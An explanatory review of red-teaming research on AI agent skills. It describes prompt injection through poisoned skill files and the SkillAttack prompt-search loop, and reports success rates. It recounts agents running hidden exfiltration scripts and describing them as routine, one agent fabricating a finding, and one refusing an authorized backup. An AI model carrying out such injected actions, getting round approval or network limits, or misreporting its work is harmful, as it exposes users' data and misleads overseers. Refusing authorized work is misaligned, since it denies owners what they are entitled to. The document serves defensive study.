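# Automated red-teaming of agent skills: how attack paths are searched for and what the results show

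## Agent skills and the search for attack paths

An agent skill is a reusable package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and skills. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the personal assistant OpenClaw are harnesses. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December, and Codex and OpenClaw now support it too. Anyone can write a skill and publish it on a registry, a public site for sharing skills, for strangers to install.

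Automated red-teaming of agent skills uses software, usually another language model, to find inputs that make a skill-using agent behave harmfully. The main reason to automate the work is that attackers adapt. An agent can refuse every attack on a fixed list and still comply with one that an attacker revised after seeing it refuse. How often that happens depends a good deal on who is attacking, what they control and how many tries they get.

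### What the agent sees, and when

A skill is a folder that must contain a file called SKILL.md, which opens with metadata (a name and a description) followed by instructions in plain prose. Anthropic's documentation of the format, *Agent Skills*, uses a harmless skill for PDF files as its example. The skill's description covers extracting text, filling in forms and merging documents. The body of SKILL.md explains how to extract text, a second file explains how to handle forms, and a script fills them in.

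The agent reads a skill in stages. At startup, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything the user types. This takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request matches a description, the agent opens SKILL.md with an ordinary shell command. This loads the instructions, normally under 5,000 tokens, into the context window, the text the model works from. The other files stay on disk until the agent has a reason to open them. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a PDF, the agent reads the main instructions but never opens the guide to forms, because there is no form to fill in. In its launch post, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), Anthropic calls this "progressive disclosure" and says it makes the format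 scale, since a skill can include any amount of material that takes up no context until the agent needs it.

Loading skills in stages affects security in two ways. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of the format's weak points, notes that the metadata of every installed skill, including its description, enters the system prompt even if the agent never activates that skill. When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context window, which is efficient but means that the agent can run code the model has never read.

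Harnesses differ in how they list and select skills. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, *Agent Skills*, Codex limits the initial list of skills to about 2% of the context window, shortens descriptions when the list grows too long, and may leave some skills out. A user can also name a skill instead of letting the model choose. These details matter when testing an attack because a malicious instruction in the body of a skill has no effect if the agent never opens the file.

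A skill has no privileges of its own, but it can direct the agent to read, change or send whatever the agent can already reach. Its instructions join the text the model works from, and its scripts run through the same command line the agent uses for everything else. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks through skill files, lists file systems, proprietary code, email and credentials among the things such agents can access. OpenClaw also supplies secrets directly. According to its *Skills* documentation page, the harness loads any key the user has configured for a skill into the host process for the length of a run.

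The specification does little to restrict any of this. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified. The field that lists a skill's permitted tools is labelled "experimental", and support for it varies between harnesses. Any limits come from the product that runs the skill. Skills that run through the Claude API sit in a container with no network access, while those in Claude Code have the same network access as any other program on the user's computer. Anthropic advises users to treat installing a skill like installing software, and OpenClaw tells them to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before use.

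### Instructions where defences expect data

Prompt injection is an attack that plants text in material a model will read, in the hope that the model will treat it as an instruction. In the familiar version, the material is a web page, an email or the output of a tool. The agent should treat such material as information, so a command in it is out of place, and many defences rely on this. Some mark off outside text with delimiters, some train the model to give it less authority than the user's request, and some scan it for anything that looks like an instruction.

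None of these fits a skill very well, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. A scanner that flags instructions would flag the entire file. Schmotz and colleagues describe this as an "instruction-instruction" conflict, in which the defender has to decide whether a file contains *bad* instructions rather than whether it contains any. Stricter designs, which work out the permitted actions in advance from the user's request, have a related problem, because people install skills so that the agent will take steps the user did not spell out.

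Bad instructions are hard to tell from good ones. If the PDF skill directs the agent to send a copy of each finished document to a certain server, the same wording could be backup policy at one company and theft at another, depending on who owns the server and what the organisation allows. The skill file can't establish either. Persistence makes the problem worse because, as Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SkillJect*, the agent may load an installed skill repeatedly as trusted guidance, whereas a hostile web page is ordinarily a one-off input.

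*Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko, 2025) was the first demonstration that skills can carry prompt injections. It appeared in October 2025, within weeks of the format's release. The researchers took a skill that Anthropic had published for editing presentations and added one line instructing the agent to run an extra script after each edit. When they asked Claude Code to change a slide, it made the change, ran the script and uploaded the presentation to an outside server, then described the step as routine in its closing summary. Claude Code asks for permission before running commands, but the researchers had chosen the option not to be asked again, and their approval for ordinary editing also covered the added script. Moving the line from the body of the file to the description made no difference.

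The same skill failed in Claude's web interface, which blocked the outgoing connection. The researchers then changed the attack so that the data would leak if a user opened a link in the agent's answer, without the agent making a connection itself. This version produced a link containing a password from the presentation. Limiting the agent's actions had stopped the original attack when reading the text had not, but one manual revision got around that limit.

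This demonstration used one skill and gave no success rate, so it doesn't show how often an agent follows a malicious skill's instructions across many skills and models. It also assumed a user who neither reads every line of the skill and its scripts nor keeps approving commands one at a time. Those assumptions are fairly modest. Schmotz and colleagues observe that skill files are long, refer to other files, and will attract users with no technical background.

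### Three test situations

Tests of skill-using agents differ first of all in who is attacking, if anyone is. The PDF skill can illustrate each case.

The first case is a *hostile prompt*. For example, a company might offer its customers a document assistant, an agent with the unmodified PDF skill installed. One customer sends a form with a request that looks ordinary but makes the agent overwrite somebody else's file. The skill isn't malicious, but it allows this because it never checks where its output goes. *SkillAttack* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation and assumes an attacker who can write any prompt but cannot change the skill, the system prompt or the environment in which the agent runs. This assumption makes most sense when the person typing the prompt does not own the agent. Someone using an agent alone on their own laptop would mostly be attacking themselves,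 unless somebody else had given them the prompt to paste in.

In a *poisoned skill* attack, the user is honest and the attacker is the skill's author or someone who has altered a copy. For example, a version of the PDF skill might appear on a registry with an extra step that sends documents elsewhere. A user who installs it and asks for a summary gets a good one, but the document is also sent elsewhere. According to Jia and colleagues, the attacker can rewrite the instructions and add files before distribution, but cannot intervene once the user has installed the skill, and controls neither the model nor the agent's choice of skill. The attack therefore has to work unattended, on tasks the attacker can only guess at.

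Some tests involve no attacker. For example, a user might ask the agent to merge the PDFs in a folder and tidy up afterwards. If the skill has no instructions for handling the originals, the agent might delete them, and a scanner for malicious code would find nothing. Testers can look for such failures by fuzzing, which means generating many varied inputs and watching for faults, or by running the agent on ordinary tasks with and without the skill.

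Results from these situations measure different things. A successful hostile prompt exposes a weakness in a skill that someone may have written in good faith. A poisoned skill tests whether the agent will follow a dishonest author, and a run without an attacker tests whether the skill and agent are dependable in ordinary use. An agent could do well on one and badly on another, so readers need to know which situation a percentage came from to interpret it.

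### Red-teaming as search

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces *red-teaming* to American military simulations of the 1960s, which tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. When software does the probing, the process becomes a search. The software tries candidates from a stock of prompts or skill versions on a target agent, meaning the model and harness under attack. Feedback from each trial may guide the next candidate. A success test determines whether an attack has worked, and an attack budget limits the number of attempts.

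The method grew out of work on chatbots. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot of 280 billion parameters and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions drew one, 18,444 in all. Training the question-writer to provoke more offensive replies pushed the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because the search had settled on one weakness. Later work refined individual prompts. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) showed an attacking model its earlier prompts, the target's responses and their scores, and had it repeatedly write an improved prompt. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) added branching, so that the attacking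 model writes several variations at each step and an evaluating model discards the weak ones before they are sent to the target. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, the full method succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests and a version without branching on 48%, while leaving out the discarding step nearly doubled the number of queries. As language models acquired tools, red-teaming moved on to prompt injection and tool misuse, with test suites such as AgentDojo and AgentHarm.

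An agent's run leaves a trajectory, the recorded sequence of its actions and the observations it received, which Duan and colleagues write as $\tau = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_T, o_T)$. If $x$ is the user's request, $s$ the skill, and $J(\tau)$ a test that returns 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, each situation above is a search for an $x$ or an $s$ that leads to $J(\tau) = 1$. With a hostile prompt, the search holds $s$ fixed and varies $x$. With a poisoned skill, it varies $s$ while the user makes ordinary requests. With no attacker, $s$ stays as its author published it, and the search is limited to requests $x$ that a well-meaning person might make.

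Trajectories also give better feedback than a yes or no. An attack path is the expected chain from an input, through a skill and a sensitive operation, to a harmful result. For the hostile request to the document assistant, the chain runs from the customer's form, through the skill's form-filling instructions, to a script that writes a file, and ends with the loss of another customer's document. When an attempt fails, the attacker can see where the run left the chain. For example, the agent may have refused the request, or opened the skill but never run the script. These failures call for different changes to the attack, so a program that can tell them apart doesn't have to vary its candidates blindly.

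The test for whether an attack succeeded needs as much scrutiny as the attack. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 100 pairs of prompts and responses. They chose Llama Guard, a safety classifier, for its low false positive rate (7%), but it missed 47% of the cases that the humans counted as successes. Agents allow a firmer check because a program, called a deterministic evaluator, can inspect the environment for a specified harmful end state, such as a deleted file. This program will miss any harm that its author did not specify, so many studies rely on a judge model, a language model used to determine from the trajectory whether the attack succeeded, although its judgments can be wrong.

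Studies usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test units in which the attack succeeds. They may define the unit as a single run, an injection or a whole skill, and an attack that works on a skill only once in many attempts can count as a full success. Some studies of poisoned skills also report a conditional ASR, which covers only the runs in which the agent engaged with the poisoned file. Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Chao and colleagues allowed up to 90 queries per harmful request, in 30 parallel conversations of at most three rounds each. That takes little compute with a chatbot, but each attempt on an agent requires an entire run with tools and files.

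A fixed test uses attacks written beforehand and does not change them in response to the target agent, which makes it easy to repeat and fair between models. Perez and colleagues noted that if no test case elicits harm, that is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. An adaptive attacker deliberately moves away from that distribution by revising attacks based on how the target responds. A good score on a fixed test therefore carries over to adaptive attacks only as far as the prewritten attacks resemble those a search would have found.

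## Fixed tests with poisoned skills

The October 2025 presentation experiment showed one agent obeying one added line. In February 2026, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues followed it with SKILL-INJECT, a fixed test that covers 23 skills. They wrote 71 injections (harmful instructions to insert into a skill) and paired them with legitimate user tasks, such as editing a document, to make 202 test cases. In each case, the skill for the task contains the injection.

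The agent works in an isolated container. When it finishes, a judge model examines the agent's final answer, the files it left behind and a log of its shell commands, then decides whether the agent did the user's task and whether it carried out the injection. The researchers ran OpenAI's models in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code and Google's in Gemini CLI.

Thirty of the injections are "obvious", because no owner of the computer would want them carried out. They include deleting the whole file system, encrypting files for ransom and sending phishing emails to every contact. The harm isn't always obvious to the agent, though. Sometimes the injected line in SKILL.md only tells it to run a script with a harmless name, and the harmful code is in the script. The other 41 are "contextual", because whether the agent should carry them out depends on what the organisation has authorized.

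### The same instruction under three policies

Schmotz and colleagues tested skill instructions such as one to copy every edited document to a backup server. They used three conditions. The agent had either no policy, a "legitimizing" policy stating that backups to this server were authorized, or a "warning" policy stating that sending files to unapproved destinations broke the data-handling rules. The researchers put the policy where each harness gave it the most authority, which was the system prompt in Claude Code and Gemini CLI and a file of standing instructions in Codex.

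An agent that skips the backup under the legitimizing policy lets down an owner who wanted the copy, while an agent that makes the backup under the warning leaks a document. A good agent would therefore follow nearly all of these instructions when the policy authorizes them and almost none after a warning. An agent that always obeys, or always refuses, gets only one of the two conditions right. Without a policy there may be no right answer, and Schmotz and colleagues describe these scenarios as arguably ambiguous, though they still count compliance as a successful attack.

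| Model | No policy | Legitimizing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.5% | 32.9% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 72.5% | 74.1% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 70.3% | 79.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67.9% | 64.7% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% | 51.4% | 48.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 51.8% | 33.1% | 38.1% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40.6% | 41.3% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.0% | 67.6% | 58.8% |
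| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.1% | 89.7% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 72.5% | 54.0% |

*How often each model carried out contextual injections in SKILL-INJECT.*

The warning helped most models, but not enough. Its largest effect was on GPT-5.2-Codex, where it lowered the rate by 20.5 points but still left it at 47.4%. Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied slightly more often after a warning, by 1.8 points each, which could easily be noise. The warning in the backup example doesn't name the server, so the agent has to infer that nobody approved it.

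The gap between the legitimizing and warning columns shows how much the policy changed each agent's behavior. The widest gap is 24.7 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. An agent that understood what it was authorized to do would have a gap close to 100. Opus 4.5 followed fewer of the instructions when the policy permitted them than when it warned against them. Schmotz and colleagues think the permission made it suspicious. In one run, Opus 4.5 set up the code repository that the user wanted, declined to run the authorized backup script, and reported that the security policy was itself part of a prompt injection.

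Opus had some reason to be cautious, since a policy that vouches for an unfamiliar server also mentioned in a skill looks a lot like an attack that has reached two places at once. The researchers had not tried to make the policy sound innocuous, and several changes to its opening and closing lines did not reliably help. Still, this caution would be a nuisance for a company with a real backup server.

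GPT-4's low score isn't evidence that it resists injections either. It completed only 24.6% of the users' tasks, largely because many of the skill files were too long for its context window, so it missed both the legitimate instructions and the injections.

Obvious injections did not do much worse than contextual ones. In single runs on eight models, the success rate of obvious injections ranged from 35.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 75.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Sonnet 4.5 carried out 61.0% of them, a higher percentage than for contextual injections. This is probably partly because some injections are in scripts, and an agent that never reads a script can't see what makes the attack obvious.

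### Scripts, descriptions and a second reader

Schmotz and colleagues compared injections that state the harmful action in SKILL.md with injections that put it in a script. The script versions succeeded in 71.8% of contextual cases, against 53.8% for plain text, and in 62.8% of obvious cases, against 53.7%. The researchers describe the average increase as over 30 points, but their table supports increases of only about 18 and 9 points. The table is the better guide because it includes the underlying rates. Many of the agents ran the script without checking it first.

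In the 2025 demonstration, moving the malicious line to the skill's description made no difference. SKILL-INJECT instead kept the injection in the body and added a sentence to the description to support it. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the extra sentence raised compliance from 38.7% to 52.8%. (Here too the text and table disagree, with an increase of 10.6 points in the text and 14.1 in the table.) The extra sentence also cancelled most of the benefit of a warning, raising compliance from 26.1% to 43.7% with the warning in place, compared with 46.8% with neither the warning nor the extra sentence.

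A second model could read each skill before anyone installs it. The researchers tested this by asking eight models to answer yes or no on whether they would recommend the skill. Seven of them approved between 88% and 99% of the clean skills, while Sonnet 4.5 approved only 47.1%. When the skills contained contextual injections, approval fell to between 1.5% and 35.3%.

The same models did much better at screening skills than they did as agents. Opus 4.5 recommended 5.9% of the injected skills when screening them but carried out 51.8% of contextual injections when working as an agent. The figures for GPT-5.2-Codex are 7.4% and 67.9%. The two tests do not use exactly the same cases, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a model can often recognise a bad instruction when screening is its only task, and miss it while doing another task.

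The screeners also handled authorization poorly. They should have approved skills whose injected instruction was covered by a legitimizing policy, but Opus 4.5 approved only 1.5% of them, GPT-5.2-Codex 4.4% and Sonnet 4.5 none. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did best with 67.6%. However, it had also approved the most injected skills when no policy authorized them (35.3%), so some of its correct approvals may be due to general leniency rather than the policy. A screener like Opus could still be useful on a public registry, where nobody has authorized backups to a stranger's server, but inside a company it would block many legitimate skills.

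### More than one attempt

An attacker can try several versions of a skill. To measure how much extra attempts help, Schmotz and colleagues ran obvious injections repeatedly and counted an injection as successful if any of its runs succeeded. In one test, they moved the injected line to five different positions and kept the user's task fixed. In another, they varied the skill, the line's position and the task together.

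When everything varied, GPT-5.2-Codex carried out 91.7% of the injections at least once, compared with 56.1% in single runs. Opus 4.5's rate rose from 41.5% to 83.3%. Even Haiku 4.5, the most resistant of the eight models, reached 72.2%.

In the test that moved only the line, the rate for GPT-5.2-Codex rose modestly, to 61.1%, but the rate for Opus 4.5 fell to 19.4%, and the rate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini fell from 75.3% to 22.2%. Five attempts cannot produce a lower rate than one on the same cases with the same judge, but here the cases and judges differed. The single runs cover 82 cases and each repeated test covers 36. Schmotz and colleagues caution that the two repeated tests use different subsets and different judge models, so readers should not compare the columns directly. This also weakens their conclusion that the position of the line is the main source of variation. A separate test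 with four alternative tasks found no significant differences, which is some evidence that the task matters little.

Repeated attempts alone are enough to explain the size of the increase. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - p)^n$. Five attempts would give about 98% at GPT-5.2-Codex's single-run rate of 56.1%, and about 93% at Opus 4.5's rate. The measured figures are a little lower, as expected if some cases are much harder than others. This is only a rough check, partly because the table's caption gives five attempts per injection, but the number varied according to the text.

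This was still a first measured step from a fixed test towards an adaptive one. It gave the attacker an attack budget, which mattered a great deal, but no feedback. The researchers had written every variant beforehand, so no attempt drew on what the agent had done in an earlier one. Duan and colleagues later reused SKILL-INJECT's poisoned skills as targets for a search that uses failed attempts to guide later ones.

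### Attacks in the files around a skill

SKILL-INJECT puts the attack inside the skill's own folder. Agents also rely on material outside that folder, such as configuration files, saved memories and reference documents, and an attacker who can poison a skill may be able to poison some of these too. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is a fixed test of such attacks. Its 155 attack cases are built from 47 tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark of how much harmless skills help agents. The cases fall into 30 categories, from forged approvals to backdoors that remain after the task ends.

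The user's request stays harmless throughout. In one case, the user wants a web page that charts stock prices, and the altered skill treats a local file of login details as part of the export. Codex with GPT-5.5 built the page and embedded a (fabricated) password in it.

Each case has its own deterministic evaluator, which checks the files from the run for a specified unsafe result. Such rules can be brittle, so Jin and colleagues also had a judge model, GPT-5.5, assess all 155 cases for three of the systems without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. The two methods agreed on 92.9% to 94.2% of the cases. This agreement supports the counts, but the harms counted differ greatly in severity. In another case, the agent audits a project's dependencies, and a planted note mentions a package that doesn't exist. The attack succeeds if the agent records the package as a genuine finding in a file that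 the poisoned skill told it to write. The result is a bad audit, but it counts as much toward the attack success rate as the leaked password does.

| Harness | Model | Attack success | Task success | Attack success among completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 34.8% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% | 53.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
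| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% | 39.7% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% | 38.7% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% | 45.8% |

*Results on SkillSafetyBench by harness and model.*

Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was the most resistant system by a wide margin, and its task success was still the second highest. GLM-5.1 was much more vulnerable in Codex than in Claude Code, while MiniMax-M2.7 was about equally vulnerable in both, so each score applies to a specific combination of harness and model.

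A harmless request makes these attacks worse because a user whose task is completed has little reason to look for anything else. The last column shows that the agent fully completed the user's task in 15 of the 24 successful attacks on Opus 4.6. Other attacks do interfere with the task. On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50.0% of the original tasks with clean skills and 31.7% under attack.

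Misleading context was the most effective route. Attacks that relied on false sources, planted examples or apparent agreement between several files succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks that tampered with the programs the agent runs. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are warier of changes to running code than of claims in documents. Attacks on running code succeeded only 11.5% of the time against GPT-5.5, but in at least some of those runs the model provider's safety filter stopped the agent before it finished the task, and the benchmark recorded that the attack did not occur. The user was safe in these runs, but they don't show how the agent would have handled the attack.

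Jin and colleagues also tested the attacks without the supporting files. With the files in place, an average of 26.3 of the 60 attacks succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4. Without them, 15 did. Nearly all of the drop came from 20 cases in which the files did something that text in a skill couldn't, such as altering a program or preserving a false memory. Successes in those cases fell from an average of 11.3 to 1. A test that edits only SKILL.md would miss most of these successes.

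Two defences had mixed results on the same 60 cases. Written guidance about which sources to trust cut successful attacks on Codex with GPT-5.4 from 25 to 18, but also cut completed tasks from 20 to 15. Three runs without the guidance had produced 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks, so the drop of 7 is only somewhat larger than the spread of 4 between those runs. Guardrails that block risky commands did not help Claude Code with GLM-5.1, which had 19 successful attacks without them and 20 with them. The guardrails intervened in six cases, but the attack still succeeded in four of them because the agent could carry out the remaining steps after one command was blocked.

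### What a fixed score can establish

A success on a fixed test proves that a particular skill can make a particular agent do a particular harmful thing. An attacker could copy that skill or write a better one, so the result sets a lower bound. If $A$ is the set of poisoned skills in the test and $S$ is everything the attacker could write, then for any one harmful goal

$$\max_{s \in S} \Pr[J(\tau) = 1] \;\geq\; \max_{s \in A} \Pr[J(\tau) = 1],$$

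where $J(\tau) = 1$ again means that the run ended in harm. The bound assumes that the judge or evaluator was right and that the real agent has the same configuration as the one in the test. It also concerns the best attack available, so it does not tell a user how likely they are to come across a poisoned skill, or how well the average attacker writes.

A fixed list of attacks also lets a developer tell whether a new version of an agent handles them better or worse than the last. A ranking of agents based on that list might not hold against an attacker who tailored the attack to each agent.

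A failed attack is harder to interpret. GPT-4 often failed to take in the injection, and OpenAI's most capable model in the SkillSafetyBench runs sometimes didn't get far enough in the task to reach the harmful step. *SkillHarm*, another benchmark of attacks through skills, attributes many apparent attack failures to agents not engaging with the poisoned file rather than resisting the attack. Such an agent might still cause harm when a task gives it a reason to open the file.

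Even for Opus 4.6, which withstood 131 of the 155 attacks in SkillSafetyBench, most of the evidence comes from running each attack only once. Schmotz and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively simple and expect that a real attacker could do much better by tailoring the injection to one task and one model.

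## Searching for harmful prompts against unchanged skills

A fixed test doesn't show how an agent would cope with an attacker who learns from its refusals. SkillAttack, a search method that Duan and colleagues published in April 2026, simulates such an attacker by using the record of each failed run to write the next hostile prompt. Duan and colleagues wanted to know whether someone who can only send requests to an agent can turn a flaw in a skill written in good faith into real harm.

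### From a suspected flaw to a prompt

Duan and colleagues write a skill as $s = (s_{\text{inst}}, s_{\text{impl}})$, where $s_{\text{inst}}$ is SKILL.md and $s_{\text{impl}}$ is everything else in the folder. Some flaws lie in one part, and others appear only when the two are combined, for example when the instructions pass a user's file name straight to a script that never checks it.

The search begins with an audit of both parts using A.I.G, an open-source scanner from Tencent in which a language model reads the skill and looks for weaknesses. The audit records each possible weakness as $v = (t, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{C})$, where $t$ is the type of harm, $\mathcal{I}$ the inputs an attacker controls, $\mathcal{O}$ the sensitive operations, and $\mathcal{C}$ the conditions that trigger the problem. For the document assistant that overwrites other people's files, the type would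 be data destruction, the input the name of the output file, the operation the script's write command, and the condition that a file of that name already exists. The types follow SKILL-INJECT's eight categories of harm: data theft, data destruction, backdoors, malware or ransomware, denial of service, phishing, manipulation and poisoning.

These records are only suspicions, because a scanner can flag a risky line of code without showing that any request would get an agent to run it. The rest of the method is meant to determine whether such a request exists.

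An attacking model turns each record into an attack path,

$$\pi = (x \to s_{\text{inst}} \to o \to b),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $o$ the sensitive operation and $b$ the unsafe behavior. It then writes a prompt that looks like a reasonable request and should lead the agent down that path. The search pursues up to five weaknesses per skill in parallel, each with its own path and prompt, so one wrong guess about which flaw matters doesn't sink the whole search.

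After each run, a judge model examines the trajectory, the files the agent changed and its final answer, and decides whether the agent showed the unsafe behavior. If it did not, the search extracts two pieces of feedback from the trajectory: the point where the run left the intended path, and the reason. The agent may have refused, cleaned up the input before using it, or wandered off into an unrelated part of the task. The attacking model revises the path first and then the prompt. In plain terms, the algorithm is:

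```
audit the skill and list up to 5 possible weaknesses
for each weakness:
    write an attack path and a first prompt
repeat for up to 5 rounds:
    for each weakness:
        run the agent with the skill and the current prompt
        if the judge finds the unsafe behavior:
            return the prompt and stop
        find where the run left the path, and why
        revise the path, then the prompt
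report failure
```

The search stops at the first success, so it shows only whether a skill can be exploited, not in how many ways. The published code has an option to continue until it has covered every weakness, which would suit a developer who wants to fix them all. Duan and colleagues encourage users to upload their attack traces to a public library as a shared defence, although attackers can read the library too.

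In each run, the agent receives only the skill and the current prompt. Duan and colleagues sometimes describe the search as "multi-turn", but the algorithm looks more like a series of separate attempts in which only the attacker retains information from earlier ones. The agent therefore can't become more cautious after repeated, slightly different versions of the same request.

### Three rounds against a job-listing skill

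Duan and colleagues trace one search in detail, against a skill that posts job listings to a recruitment platform and checks LinkedIn for updates. The skill uses two scripts that make outgoing web requests, and the agent ran on Doubao Seed 1.8. The audit listed data theft, denial of service and phishing as possible weaknesses, and the example follows data theft. One script had an access credential for the platform written into its code. The attack path was for the agent to open that script, extract the credential and send it to an outside address.

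In the first round, the agent answered from general knowledge without opening any files. The feedback noted that the agent hadn't read the script and recommended asking it more explicitly to do so. In the second round, the agent claimed to have found a credential, but the trajectory and the record of changed files were both empty. The agent had made up the finding, and the judge rejected it. In the third round, the attacking model made inspecting the files the main point of the request. The agent tried to read the scripts folder, which revealed the credential and the platform's address, and the judge recorded a success.

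Duan and colleagues don't describe a refusal in either failed round. The agent hadn't engaged, as in some failed attacks on fixed tests. In round two, the agent's answer looked like a successful theft, which shows why a judge has to check the trajectory as well as the answer.

The third round is less alarming than the label "data exfiltration" suggests. The intended path ended with the credential leaving the machine, but the account of the successful run describes only attempts to read it. The credential was also in a script in a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, so anyone could have downloaded it. The example illustrates well how feedback steers a search, but it is rather weak evidence of the damage a search can do.

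### What the search found

The main experiment ran ten models in OpenClaw on SKILL-INJECT's 71 poisoned skills and on the 100 most popular skills on ClawHub at the time, which were presumably written without harmful intent. GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview did the auditing and judging.

Duan and colleagues compared SkillAttack with two simpler attacks. In the "direct" attack, GPT-5.4 wrote one openly malicious prompt for each skill. The other attack was used only on the poisoned skills and relied on the injection in the skill file and the task that SKILL-INJECT pairs with it. The attack success rate is the share of skills for which at least one attempt succeeded.

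| Model | Obvious: direct | Obvious: SKILL-INJECT | Obvious: SkillAttack | Contextual: direct | Contextual: SKILL-INJECT | Contextual: SkillAttack | Popular: direct | Popular: SkillAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 13% | 87% | 5% | 19% | 71% | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 10% | 27% | 83% | 10% | 12% | 76% | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 17% | 77% | 2% | 20% | 64% | 1% | 10% |
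| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | 13% | 20% | 87% | 7% | 10% | 68% | 1% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7% | 27% | 93% | 0% | 5% | 85% | 2% | 15% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 10% | 20% | 73% | 2% | 5% | 56% | 2% | 11% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 27% | 83% | 4% | 7% | 78% | 2% | 9% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 20% | 77% | 2% | 15% | 68% | 3% | 26% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 13% | 40% | 90% | 10% | 15% | 71% | 2% | 19% |
| Hunyuan 2.0 Instruct | 13% | 43% | 90% | 12% | 20% | 88% | 4% | 23% |

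*Share of skills on which each attack succeeded at least once, by model and skill collection.*

In their abstract, Duan and colleagues give a range of 73% to 93% for "adversarial skills", but this covers only the obvious injections. The range for contextual injections is 56% to 88%. Across all 71 poisoned skills, the figures would run from about 63% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to about 89% for Kimi K2.5 and Hunyuan 2.0 Instruct.

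The popular skills are the better test of Duan and colleagues' question, and the search succeeded on between 9% and 26% of them. That is far less than on the poisoned skills, but it is still a lot for an attacker who changed only the prompt, if the successes are real.

Duan and colleagues argue that, because no model resisted the search well, the weakness comes from the way agents run skills rather than from any one model's safety training. The results for popular skills don't fit this explanation very well. The search succeeded against GLM-5 on nearly three times as many skills as against MiniMax M2.5, although both were tested on the same hundred. GLM-5 was also one of the more resistant models on obvious injections, so the ranking of models changes between collections. Because every run used OpenClaw, the experiment can't show whether the problem lies with skills in general or with that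 harness.

The kinds of harm depended heavily on the skills. On obvious injections, successes were spread over many types of harm, five of which each accounted for more than 10%. On contextual injections, manipulation made up more than half. On popular skills, data theft and malware or ransomware together accounted for over 70%, which Duan and colleagues attribute to the data handling and code execution that such skills routinely perform. A red team that divided its attempts evenly across the eight types would waste many of them on most skills, which is a reason to audit each skill before attacking it.

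### Twenty-five runs against one

SkillAttack uses up to 25 runs on a skill (five rounds on each of five weaknesses), while the direct attack uses only one. A difference in their success rates could therefore come from the quality of the prompts, the number of tries, or both.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of tries could matter. The direct attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 on 2% of popular skills. The formula applied earlier to SKILL-INJECT's repeated attempts gives, for 25 independent runs at 2%,

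$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{25} \approx 0.40.$$

SkillAttack reached 23%, and by this estimate an attacker who kept sending crude prompts would have done better. On contextual injections, the two approaches are about equal, since a 5% chance per run becomes 72% after 25 runs and SkillAttack reached 71%. On obvious injections, SkillAttack did much better, reaching 87% compared with the 53% that a 3% chance per run would give after 25 runs.

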